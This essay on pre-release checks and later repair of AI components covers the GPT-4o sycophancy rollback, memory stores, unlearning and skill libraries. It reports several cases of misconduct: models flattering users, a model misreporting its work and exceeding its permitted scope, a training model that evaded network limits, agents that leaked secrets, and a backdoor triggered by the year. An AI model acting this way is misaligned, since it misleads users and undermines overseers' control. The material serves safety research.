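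Some checks before release slow delivery without reducing failures. DORA, a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google, found that teams needing approval from a manager or board outside the team delivered changes more slowly and took longer to restore service. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. DORA recommends replacing outside approval with review by colleagues and automated tests, which also check changes before release.

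The finding comes from surveys in which volunteers described their own teams' practices and estimated their teams' delivery speed and failure rates. Organisations with riskier systems or a history of failures may be more likely to set up approval boards, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether the finding reflects this or an effect of the boards. The finding is still a reason to measure whether an approval step catches any problems.

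### Two model releases

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through a process with several checks.

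The update passed most of its offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and other subjects. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the checks required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

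This fault was especially hard to catch because the update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also uses in its A/B tests. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so training on the ratings could make the model more sycophantic and also improve its test results. Passing a check is weak evidence that a model is free of a fault if the check rewards the behaviour that caused it.

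OpenAI had also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use feedback and memory, and more recent data. The company's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. OpenAI did test the combined model, as a merge queue would, but it had no test for sycophancy, so the testing didn't prevent the problem.

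The repair was quick. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage.

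This case supports both repairing components afterwards and checking them beforehand. Repair worked because OpenAI had kept the previous version and because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a subtle fault soon produced complaints and other signs. A faulty skill in one company's library might go unnoticed for months. Restoring the old model also could not undo anything users had done on the new one's advice. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and allowing behavioural problems to block a release even when A/B results look good.

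OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe.

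Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the same model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make a model persist through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. A check that counted only completed tasks could have supported the release.

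The rejection seems to have delayed OpenAI's work without wasting all of it. The company upgraded its cheaper model, Sol, to version 6.1 at its developer conference in September and later moved Sol and Astra to 6.2, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was available to ChatGPT subscribers and developers, as InfoCity reported in *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on several tests and cost less to use.

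OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity risk and "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. It is the company's first public model to be rated "high" in the second category. OpenAI also extended its monitoring and tightened its filters. The release alone doesn't show that OpenAI removed the fault it found in GPT-6.1. The new model may behave better, or the safeguards may block more of its bad behavior.

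### Where models differ from code

Software practice is only a partial guide, because a learned component seldom has a full specification. A programmer can state exactly what a sorting function should return, but nobody has written down everything a helpful model should and shouldn't do. Even a single property, such as staying within permission, can be hard to specify, and two tests concerning it ranked the same two models in opposite orders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

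Tests can also be too strict, even for ordinary code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems that uses tests to check models' solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark could be much lower because of how OpenAI chose the problems, but those 82 alone are 16% of it.

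This happened in a benchmark that human developers had already screened. A false rejection looks like a real failure until somebody examines the solution, so an operator who only counts rejections may believe that a strict check is working well. Candidates that solve a problem in a way the test's author didn't expect are probably the most likely to be wrongly rejected.

A reviewer can read a change to code line by line and see everything that differs from the previous version. Comparing two versions of a model's weights gives a very long list of changed numbers that doesn't show how the model's behavior will change. This also makes it harder to find the cause of a fault. Engineers can remove one suspect change from a program and run the tests again within minutes or hours. To separate the effects of four changes to a model's training, they might have to train up to 15 versions, one for each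 combination of changes.

A model's results also vary between runs. A conventional program usually gives the same output for the same input, so one test of that input is usually enough. A model may handle the same input well 99 times and badly the next. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, a check of 100 independent runs has a 37% chance of missing it. It takes about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

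A candidate model can also do harm before its release because, unlike a code change awaiting review, it has to run during training and testing. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet access got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A check before release can't prevent this kind of damage, so the test environment needs its own protection.

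### More changes than reviewers

Model-written changes can also arrive faster than people can review them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI tools. Output meant the number of pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review first) that entered the shared code. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

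By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

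Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. If human review had been stopping many serious faults, one might have expected the number of reverts to jump. In the week or two after an AI-written change entered the code, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

This is some evidence that a team can replace part of its human review without a sudden drop in quality. It doesn't show that human review had been useless, because automated review grew at the same time and may have caught some of the same faults. He et al. also warn that reverts are a poor measure of quality. Developers revert a change only if they notice a problem, and the growing volume of other changes lowers the share of reverts. The AI label may also have gone mainly to safer changes.

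The burden on reviewers was easier to see. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, though they didn't go through more rounds of revision. The company kept up with the volume mainly by letting changes bypass human review, and late in the study it began to let AI tools approve some changes automatically.

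Human review has declined similarly at other organisations, though not everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for much of it. Among contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, but only to about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout.

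The changes that get less scrutiny are not necessarily the ones that need it least. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examines, most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without an explicit review, and about two thirds of all such AI-assisted requests came from people with no ownership of the code concerned. Projects approved AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little ownership than when they came from core members. The pattern was the reverse for changes written by people alone.

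He and colleagues recommend that companies plan their review capacity along with their output, decide in advance which changes can go in without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. An operator of a skill library could likewise reserve human review for skills that many other skills call or that can send payments, and use automated tests alone for isolated, easily replaced ones.

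## Why removal after admission can be incomplete

An isolated skill is easy to replace because nothing else has adapted to it. Once other parts of a system have adapted to a faulty component, deleting or correcting it may leave its effects in place, and correcting it can make the whole system work worse. The third premise, that some faults cannot be completely removed after admission, therefore depends on how far a fault has spread. It may have reached other records in the same store, a model's weights, or people and systems outside the operator's control.

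### Parts that have adapted to a fault

Suppose the rainfall program reports totals that are 20% too low. An agent is writing the drought skill, which should flag any city with less than 50 mm of rain in a month. The skill flags too many cities, so the agent lowers the threshold to 40 mm. The two errors cancel out. A city with 45 mm of rain appears to have 36 mm, and the skill rightly flags it. Then somebody corrects the rainfall program. The program now reports the city's 45 mm correctly, but that is above the 40 mm threshold, so the skill fails to flag the city.

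A developer who needs a model for a slightly different task may train a second model to correct the first one's output, and later a third to correct the second. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls such chains *correction cascades*. Improving the first model then disrupts the corrections that depend on it. The underlying problem is *entanglement*, meaning that a model combines its inputs so that changing one changes how it uses the others. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) describes the same effect in complex models built from smaller trained ones.

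The obvious remedy is to adjust the later parts after each correction, as somebody could do by setting the drought threshold back to 50 mm. But Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, show that this may not be enough. They study systems in which an upstream model passes its output to a downstream model, and developers train the two separately. An update is a *self-defeating improvement* if the upstream model does better on its own test while a downstream model does worse on its own, even after retraining on the new output. They split the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts:

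avoidable error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error is the loss that would remain even with the best possible downstream model, because the upstream output lacks information that model needs. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, but a downstream model could then no longer use its output to identify breeds. Approximation error rises if the downstream model is too simple to use the new output, and estimation error rises if it has too few training examples to learn how. In one of the paper's illustrations, six labelled examples were enough to train a good classifier before the upstream model improved, but not afterwards.

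A system with two upstream models can also fail if their errors tend to offset each other and only one model is corrected. The other model's errors are then no longer offset, much as in the rainfall example. Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. They note that better upstream models often help the models downstream, and they don't claim that self-defeating improvements are the usual result. Still, an operator who corrects a widely used component has to retest everything that depends on it, and may need to rebuild some of it.

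### How five memory stores treat a revoked record

Removal should be simpler in a memory store, where the operator can delete a record without retraining. Shen and colleagues, whose tests of outdated policies appear in the first section, studied the memory systems Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. Their nine scenarios involved harmful actions that only the revoked policy allowed, such as sending personal data to outside companies, reading card numbers aloud and deleting backups. They ran nine models from six companies ten times each on every scenario, for a total of 810 trials per configuration.

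Unsafe actions were about equally common with Graphiti (44.2%) and with mem0 when its protective filter was off (42.1%). The revoked policies tended to use more absolute wording than their replacements, which may explain why similarity search ranked them first. More capable models were no safer. Rates of unsafe actions ranged from 15.0% to 60.0% across models, and both extremes were among the cheaper, faster models.

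Agents took the unsafe action in 12.9% of trials where a rule in their standing instructions forbade it and in 81.0% of trials without such a rule, although the two sets of scenarios also differed in other ways. Most of the rule violations came from one scenario, about deleting backups, where the rule allowed an exception with written approval.

In these trials the researchers entered the records themselves and, when a system allowed it, marked the old policy as revoked. Langmem and cognee then deleted the old policy, while mem0 withheld it by default. Removal was much less reliable when the researchers supplied plain text and left each system to detect that one policy replaced another. Cognee, langmem and mem0 kept both policies and recorded no revocation in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti recorded the revocation in four and Zep in six. So a user who tells an agent that a rule has changed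 can't assume that the store has revoked or removed the old one.

### A conclusion that outlives its source

Withholding every revoked record brought unsafe actions down to zero in these trials, but the agents only read from the store. In an appendix, Shen and colleagues test what happens when an agent also writes down what it decided. The scenario about approving software releases shows how a faulty record can affect later work even after the filter has removed it from view:

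1. The store holds an old policy, under which one reviewer is enough, and a new policy that forbids this. The old one has a mark saying that it is revoked.
2. An agent reads the text of both policies without the mark, follows the old one and approves a release.
3. The agent saves its decision. The store treats this as a new fact and marks it as current.
4. The operator turns on the filter, which checks each record's own mark. It withholds the old policy and returns the new policy and the saved decision.
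5. Another agent gets a related task. It reads the new policy next to a more recent record of a decision that contradicts it, and may follow the decision.

The filter works correctly, but it misses the saved decision because that record has no revocation mark and no link to the policy it was based on. Checking who wrote the record wouldn't help either, since the organisation's own agent wrote it. Withholding the older of two conflicting records might make matters worse, because the older one is now the correct policy.

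The researchers ran this test on Graphiti. The first agent read without a filter and acted unsafely in 714 of 1,620 runs. In about half of those runs, the researchers wrote the agent's decision into the store as an explicit record, and in the rest they passed it through Graphiti's ordinary process for taking in text. In three more rounds, they gave new agents related tasks with the filter on.

| How the decision reached the store | Decisions kept as current records | Unsafe, round 1 | Unsafe, round 2 | Unsafe, round 3 |
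|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written as an explicit record | 356 of 356 | 71.6% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| Through ordinary processing | 22 of 358 | 7.5% | 7.8% | 12.8% |

Graphiti's ordinary processing discarded most of the decisions. It stored only 43 and marked 21 of those as superseded without any instruction to do so. When a decision remained a current record, the next agent acted unsafely in 19 of 22 runs despite the filter. The danger is therefore greatest in applications that deliberately log their agents' decisions, which many organisations would consider good practice.

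These percentages cover only runs in which the first agent had already acted unsafely, so they don't estimate how often an ordinary system would fail. In another test, three agents shared a store and the filter covered every read from the beginning. None of the 810 runs produced an unsafe action. The filter gave only partial protection when it was turned on after the first agent had read the revoked policy.

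A second agent may also fail to notice the problem. In the shared-store test without the filter, a reviewing agent answered a separate question about what the policy required, without seeing the first agent's reasoning. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 96.3% of cases, compared with 81.7% when the first agent's decision was not in the store. Both agents drew on the same faulty record, so the reviewer's agreement was weak evidence that the decision was right.

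### Errors that fade without repair

Some stores recover without any repair. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied an agent that answers questions from a store and writes each answer back into it. The store never deletes anything, so false records can only shrink as a share of the total. If f is the false share, n the number of records and G(f) the chance that the next record is false, each new record changes f by about

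(G(f) − f) / n

Suppose 60 of the 100 records in a store are false. Adding the next answer lowers the expected false share by about 0.2 percentage points if that answer has a 40% chance of being false, and raises it by about the same amount if the chance is 80%.

All 220 runs began with a store in which 90% of the records were false. Of those runs, 39 ended with a mostly clean store, 173 with an almost entirely false one, and eight in between. The outcome depended mainly on how readily the model copied the false records it retrieved.

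Models copied retrieved records less often when they had already learned the answer. On questions about real facts, when every retrieved record was false, the chance of copying fell from 71% for the facts a model had learned least well to 41% for those it had learned best. A model may well reject a record that gives the wrong capital of a country. It has no comparable information about whether March was dry in Hull or how many reviewers a company requires, so it is least likely to reject false private records like these.

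Chen and colleagues also tried to help the store recover. Adding a fixed number of verified records worked better the earlier they were added. In a small set of runs, the share of stores that ended almost entirely false fell from 47% to 20% with the earliest additions but only to 40% with the latest, and earlier additions also worked better in a larger set. Labelling records with their origin made no difference unless the label correlated with whether the records were true. Admitting only answers that agreed with the store's existing contents left it 99.3% false, because most of those contents were already false.

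The agents in these experiments retrieved records at random. Ranking records by similarity, as Graphiti and similar systems do, changed the share of captured stores by 50 percentage points. The experiments therefore show that a store can clean itself, but they are a poor guide to how likely this is in practice.

### Repairs that remove too much

An operator can ask an agent to clean up its own memory. *MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In each case, harmful content reaches the agent during ordinary work. In one example, a supplier's document gives payment instructions that are valid only until 30 June. If the agent stores them without the date, it treats them as permanent and pays a July invoice into the wrong account.

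The harmful content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases. Agents then received the same neutral repair request, which didn't identify the harmful record. A repair counted as a success only if it removed or neutralised the harmful content and preserved the meaning of every sound memory that the case required. Agents removed the harmful content in 86.3% of the affected cases, kept all the required memories in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%.

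In about 30% of cases, the agent removed the fault but also lost a sound record. This resembles a false rejection by an admission check, but it can do more damage because other work may already rely on the lost record. A test that checked only whether the fault was gone would have missed this loss.

Repair success varied widely. With the memory system A-MEM and the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repair succeeded in 87.6% of cases under the agent program OpenClaw but in 21.2% under another, Hermes. An operator would therefore have to test the exact combination of memory system, model and agent program in use. Each case was run only once per combination, and a model judged most of the results. Its judgements matched those of human annotators in about 91% of a sample of 500.

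The benchmark also tests a fairly easy kind of repair. The clean-up starts from a copy of the memory as it was before any agent had acted on the harmful content, so there are no later decisions to find and correct. The clean-up would probably work less well on a system that had used that content for a month.

### Retraining without the faulty data

Model weights are harder to repair than stores because they contain no separate record of each training example to delete. Each example slightly changes many weights, and later examples change the same weights again. Removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model is called *machine unlearning*.

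*Exact unlearning* means retraining the model from scratch without the faulty examples. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) explains that this removes the examples' influence completely but is often too expensive to repeat for every removal request. It also requires the developer to know which examples are faulty and to have kept the rest.

In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed *sharded training* to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The developer divides the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each. To answer a question, the system combines the models' predictions, for instance by a vote. If an example proves faulty, the developer has to retrain only the model for its shard. The developer can also add each shard's data in slices and save the model after every slice, so that retraining starts from the last version saved before the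 faulty example was added.

If the training data is split into 20 equal shards, removing one example means retraining on one shard, which takes about 5% of the compute of a full training run. The saving shrinks quickly if the faulty examples are scattered. Thirty faulty examples spread at random would affect about 16 of the 20 shards on average, so retraining would take nearly 80% of the compute of a full run. If all 30 came from one unreliable source, and the developer had put everything from that source in a single shard, retraining would still take about 5%.

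The developer has to choose the shards before training, usually without knowing where the faults will be. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which may make its predictions worse, and the system has to run 20 models instead of one. These drawbacks may be acceptable for small classifiers, but a large language model depends on learning from all its data together, so sharding would probably make it much less capable.

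### Making a model behave as if it had never seen the data

*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the trained model instead of starting again. The goal is a model that behaves almost as if the developer had retrained it without the faulty examples. Researchers often state this as a condition on probabilities. Let M be the unlearned model, A the retrained one, and T any set of possible results. The method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every T,

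e^(−ε) · (P(A in T) − δ) ≤ P(M in T) ≤ e^ε · P(A in T) + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the two models have the same distribution, and the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no result is more than about 1.1 times as likely under one model as under the other.

Hsu and colleagues show that a model can satisfy this condition and still retain traces of what it was supposed to forget. They tested image classifiers on the removed pictures after making changes too small for a person to notice. For more than 7% of the removed pictures in a standard set of small photographs, the unlearned model could still recognise altered versions that a retrained model could not. They also prove that some disagreement between the two models is inevitable when the inputs have many dimensions, as images do.

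Unlearning can also damage knowledge that developers want to keep. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026) examined methods that remove a whole category from an image classifier. Many of these methods preserved average accuracy on the remaining categories but did noticeably worse on the pictures that most resembled the removed ones. Chen and colleagues' repair benchmark showed a similar loss of memories, but the operator of a memory store can at least list what has disappeared.

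A low score on the removed category doesn't prove that the model has forgotten it, because the model may still group that category's pictures together internally. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) recommends comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the category. Even a model that has never seen the category may learn it easily, so only a difference between the two models suggests that something remains. The paper reports such a difference for some current methods. But the comparison requires a retrained model, and approximate unlearning exists to avoid retraining. A developer may be able to make the comparison on a small model, but the result may not apply to a large one.

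Further training can restore removed knowledge. This is a particular concern when someone does this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident. Dehghani and colleagues cite an experiment in which image classifiers recovered forgotten examples after training only on data the developers had meant to keep. A persistent system that continues to learn could therefore undo its own repair, so its operator would have to repeat the test after each update.

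### Filtering before training and suppression during it

If weights are so hard to repair, it may be better to keep unwanted material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text related to biological weapons and training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models resisted relearning this material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by existing methods applied after training, and they performed no worse on unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so other safeguards were still needed.

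In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and trained models to do badly on the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless substitute and trained models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters. They ranked web documents by medical content with a classifier and removed the highest-ranked ones, up to 20% of the text. Ordinary training steps make the training text more probable to the model. After every 50 of these, the researchers took one step in the opposite direction, to make the most medical of the removed documents less probable.

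They then trained each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens of this training it needed to predict such text as well as a model trained without filtering.

| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters | Rise in loss on biology questions, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
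| Removing individual words and phrases | 0.16 million | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

In the largest model, suppression during training required about 20 times as many tokens as removing documents alone and 14 times as many as adding unlearning afterwards. The last column measures damage to knowledge of a neighbouring subject that the model was supposed to keep, relative to a model without filtering. Suppression caused about half as much damage as unlearning.

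Every method eventually failed, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the text the largest model had trained on. It is also far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about biological threats. The studies also removed different documents and used models of different sizes. Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning only to a model that had already trained on filtered data, so *Deep Ignorance* is better evidence for comparing filtering with unlearning alone.

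In both experiments, the developers could name the unwanted subject in advance. Filtering and suppression need a classifier to identify the unwanted text before or during training, so neither can be used against a mistake that nobody knows about until the model is in use. Both experiments also measure resistance to someone trying to restore the knowledge. If a model has learned a wrong fact from a few bad examples, probably nobody will try to teach it the mistake again, and a modest correction after training may be enough. The case for acting before training is therefore strongest when developers know what to exclude and expect other people to modify the model.

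### A planted fault that survived safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) is the best-known evidence that later training can fail to remove a fault. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour, which persisted most reliably in the largest models. One method was to search for prompts that produced bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. This taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so the fault became harder to find but remained just as dangerous.

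Later results were more mixed. Price and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after the end of their training data. Ordinary training on helpful and harmless answers worked well against that fault but badly against simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Researchers at Anthropic also found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of the sleeper-agent models to predict very accurately when they were about to misbehave. An operator might therefore be able to detect and block a fault that training can't remove.

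All these faults were deliberate, and the models are now more than two years old. The experiments show that a fault can survive safety training, but not how often ordinary training produces equally persistent faults.

### Preparing for repair in advance

Defenders of later repair can reply that many of these failures come from poor records. If every stored item listed the items its author had read, the operator could start from the revoked policy and find the decision an agent based on it. The operator could also trace the link from the rainfall program to the record about Hull. Saved versions would let the operator restore the state before the fault, and a log of the training data would show which models had learned from a bad example.

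The list has to name what an item depends on as well as who wrote it, because in the stores that Shen and colleagues tested, legitimate authors wrote both the revoked policy and the decisions based on it. But a list of everything an agent has read will be too long. Most of those stores returned up to ten records for each question, and perhaps only one or two affected the answer. If agents write three new records after reading each one, a faulty record has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 possible descendants after four generations. The operator can withhold all 120 during a review, but deleting them would probably destroy many sound records.

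Some uses never appear in the list. Sculley and colleagues use the term *undeclared consumers* for people or programs that use a model's output without the model owner's knowledge, such as an employee who copies a rainfall total into a spreadsheet. Tracking works only if the system controls access to its output.

Saved versions of a model reduce the training needed to repair its weights. If a faulty batch of data first appeared three quarters of the way through training, the developer can return to a version from just before that point and repeat only the last quarter without the batch. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a version from which training can resume is usually several times larger. A large company can afford to keep 100 of these larger files. The developer must also have recorded the order in which the model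 saw its data, because it is impossible to reconstruct from the weights.

Like an admission check, these preparations take effort on every component, before the operator knows which will prove faulty. Suppose recording a skill's origins takes the equivalent of half a minute. If one skill in ten is faulty, the records are worthwhile only when they save more than 5 minutes on each faulty skill. With the admission check from the earlier example, only about 2.4% of the admitted skills are faulty, so the records have to save more than 21 minutes on each. A good check therefore weakens the case for detailed records, but they remain worthwhile where D, the total loss from an admitted fault, is high and tracing makes up much of it.

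Without such records, the operator can still search by date. In the software-release example, that means reviewing everything agents wrote between the day the old policy was revoked and the day the filter started running. This may be quick if only a few days passed, but after a year in a busy company it could mean rereading most of the store.

### Effects outside the system

A record of origins cannot reverse a payment or make someone forget a secret. In another test, Shen and colleagues gave agents imitation tools and a made-up password or key to protect. With no filter, agents used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs, and in nine of those runs they sent the secret to an outside destination or put it in a report. When the first agent had acted dangerously and saved its decision, a second agent repeated the action in 42 of 62 runs. Filtering what the second agent read reduced this to 13 runs,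 but had no effect on what the first agent had already sent.

If a real secret leaked, the operator could only replace it and find out who had used it in the meantime. Other effects outside the system also have to be compensated for rather than deleted, for example by refunding a wrong payment or correcting a false report sent to a client. These steps limit the damage, but they can't restore a harvest that a client has already cancelled because of a false drought warning.

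Publishing a model's weights has the same result. A developer who finds a fault can correct the official version, but people who have downloaded the old one can keep using it, train it further and pass it on. For such a model, or for a skill that can send money or private data, part of D stays the same no matter how good the developer's repair tools are.

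## Admission checks in skill libraries and agent memories

Skills and memory records are the easiest learned components to check before they enter the system, because a reviewer can read them and an agent can attempt the same tasks with and without a new skill. Whether these checks are worthwhile depends on how many candidates are faulty (premise 1) and whether a check can find the faulty ones without too much effort (premise 4).

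### How many skills are faulty

The pass rates quoted in the first section (16.2 points higher with skills curated by people, 1.3 points lower with skills that models wrote for themselves) come from a benchmark called SkillsBench. *SkillGLoW* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the models wrote their skills from the task description alone. The result is therefore weak evidence about skills that an agent writes after completing a task.

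An average also doesn't show how many skills help and how many do harm. SWE-Skills-Bench tested 49 public software engineering skills separately. They raised the pass rate by 1.2% on average, but only seven helped, while 39 made no difference and three made agents perform worse. The share of faulty skills is 6% if "faulty" means harmful, and 86% if it means failing to improve results.

Useless skills are also a problem, because an agent spends tokens reading them and may pick one over a better skill. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a model had to condense its experience of two unrelated tasks into one skill, and wrote that the tasks shared only general engineering discipline. The resulting skill advised agents to gather direct evidence and report conclusions cautiously, which a capable model probably does anyway.

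Skills based on real attempts do better on average, but some still do harm. Yan and colleagues tested Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts reusable workflows from past attempts and adds them without testing. The pass rate rose in eight of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, fell in three and stayed the same in one. Only one of the three falls was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

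Malicious skills are much rarer. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 157 among 98,380 public skills, or about one in 627. By Deming's rule, a perfect check for malicious skills would be worth running if the damage from one such skill were more than 627 times the cost of the check. A skill that steals a password could easily do that much damage, but a slightly inefficient one wouldn't, so a library may need a check for malicious skills but not one for inefficient skills.

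### Testing a revised library

SkillGLoW, the system that Yan and colleagues built, admits skills by measuring what they do. It works in rounds on a fixed set of tasks:

1. The agent attempts every task and writes notes on what worked.
2. The system groups tasks that the agent solved in similar ways and condenses each group's notes into one skill. Together, these skills form a revised library.
3. The agent attempts all the tasks again with the revised library and without any notes on individual tasks. Each attempt receives a score between 0 and 1, and the system averages the scores.
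4. The system compares this average with a threshold. It starts from the score of the standing library or the score without any skills, whichever is higher. If any measurement in the previous round was higher still, it uses that instead.
5. It commits the revised library if the new average is no more than 0.02 below that figure. Otherwise the standing library stays.

Suppose the agent scores 0.40 without skills and 0.55 with the standing library, and the best measurement in the previous round was 0.57. A revised library then has to score at least 0.55, which is 0.02 below that best measurement. The allowance exists because the same agent can score differently on the same tasks. Pass rates in repeated measurements without skills had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Two of the libraries that SkillGLoW admitted had scored below the comparison figure, by 1.1 and 1.8 points.

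The system accepts or rejects the whole library at once, so a bad skill can get in if the others are good enough. In one run, the largest group contained eight command-line tasks that had little in common, including a debugging session and the recovery of a database log. The skill condensed from them fixed one of the eight tasks and broke another, but it still entered the library because the library as a whole scored well enough. A few bad skills can also keep out several good ones. Testing each skill separately would avoid both problems but would require many more runs.

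The check requires almost no extra computation because the first pass of each new round also tests the previous round's candidate. Each run of the system consists of nine passes through the tasks, so the 20 software repair tasks take 180 attempts, none of them added by the check. However, the agent has to use the untested library during that first pass. This does no harm in a benchmark, but in a live service, customers would be the first to encounter the library's faults. An operator could avoid this by rerunning a saved set of past tasks in a test environment, though this would require extra attempts.

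SkillGLoW also tests the library on the same tasks the agent learned from, so a skill that only stored the answers could pass. Yan and colleagues therefore tried the finished libraries on new tasks. On 60 household tasks in a simulated home, the average pass rate rose from 73.9% without skills to 83.9%, and all three models improved. On 30 software repair tasks, one model's pass rate rose from 40.0% to 45.6%. The libraries evidently contained some reusable procedures, but these tests came after the admission decision.

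### Counting repairs and new failures

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLGEN*, separate the tasks used for learning from those used for checking. Their system produces one skill for each combination of model and benchmark:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks without a skill. The system uses 70% of them for learning and reserves the other 30% for the check.
2. A model compares failed attempts with similar successful ones and writes a skill that describes what to do and which mistakes to avoid.
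3. The agent attempts the reserved tasks again with the skill.
4. The system counts *repairs*, tasks that failed before and now succeed, and *regressions*, tasks that succeeded before and now fail.
5. A model uses the results to revise the skill, and the check starts again, for up to eight versions.
6. The system picks the version with the largest net gain, meaning repairs minus regressions. It admits that version only if the gain is at least 2 and at least 5% of the number of reserved tasks. If the gain is smaller, the agent works without a skill.

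Suppose the check uses 40 questions about rainfall, so that the skill needs a net gain of 2. The agent answers 25 correctly without the skill. The first version gives these results:

| | Correct with the skill | Wrong with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the skill | 22 | 3 |
| Wrong without the skill | 4 | 11 |

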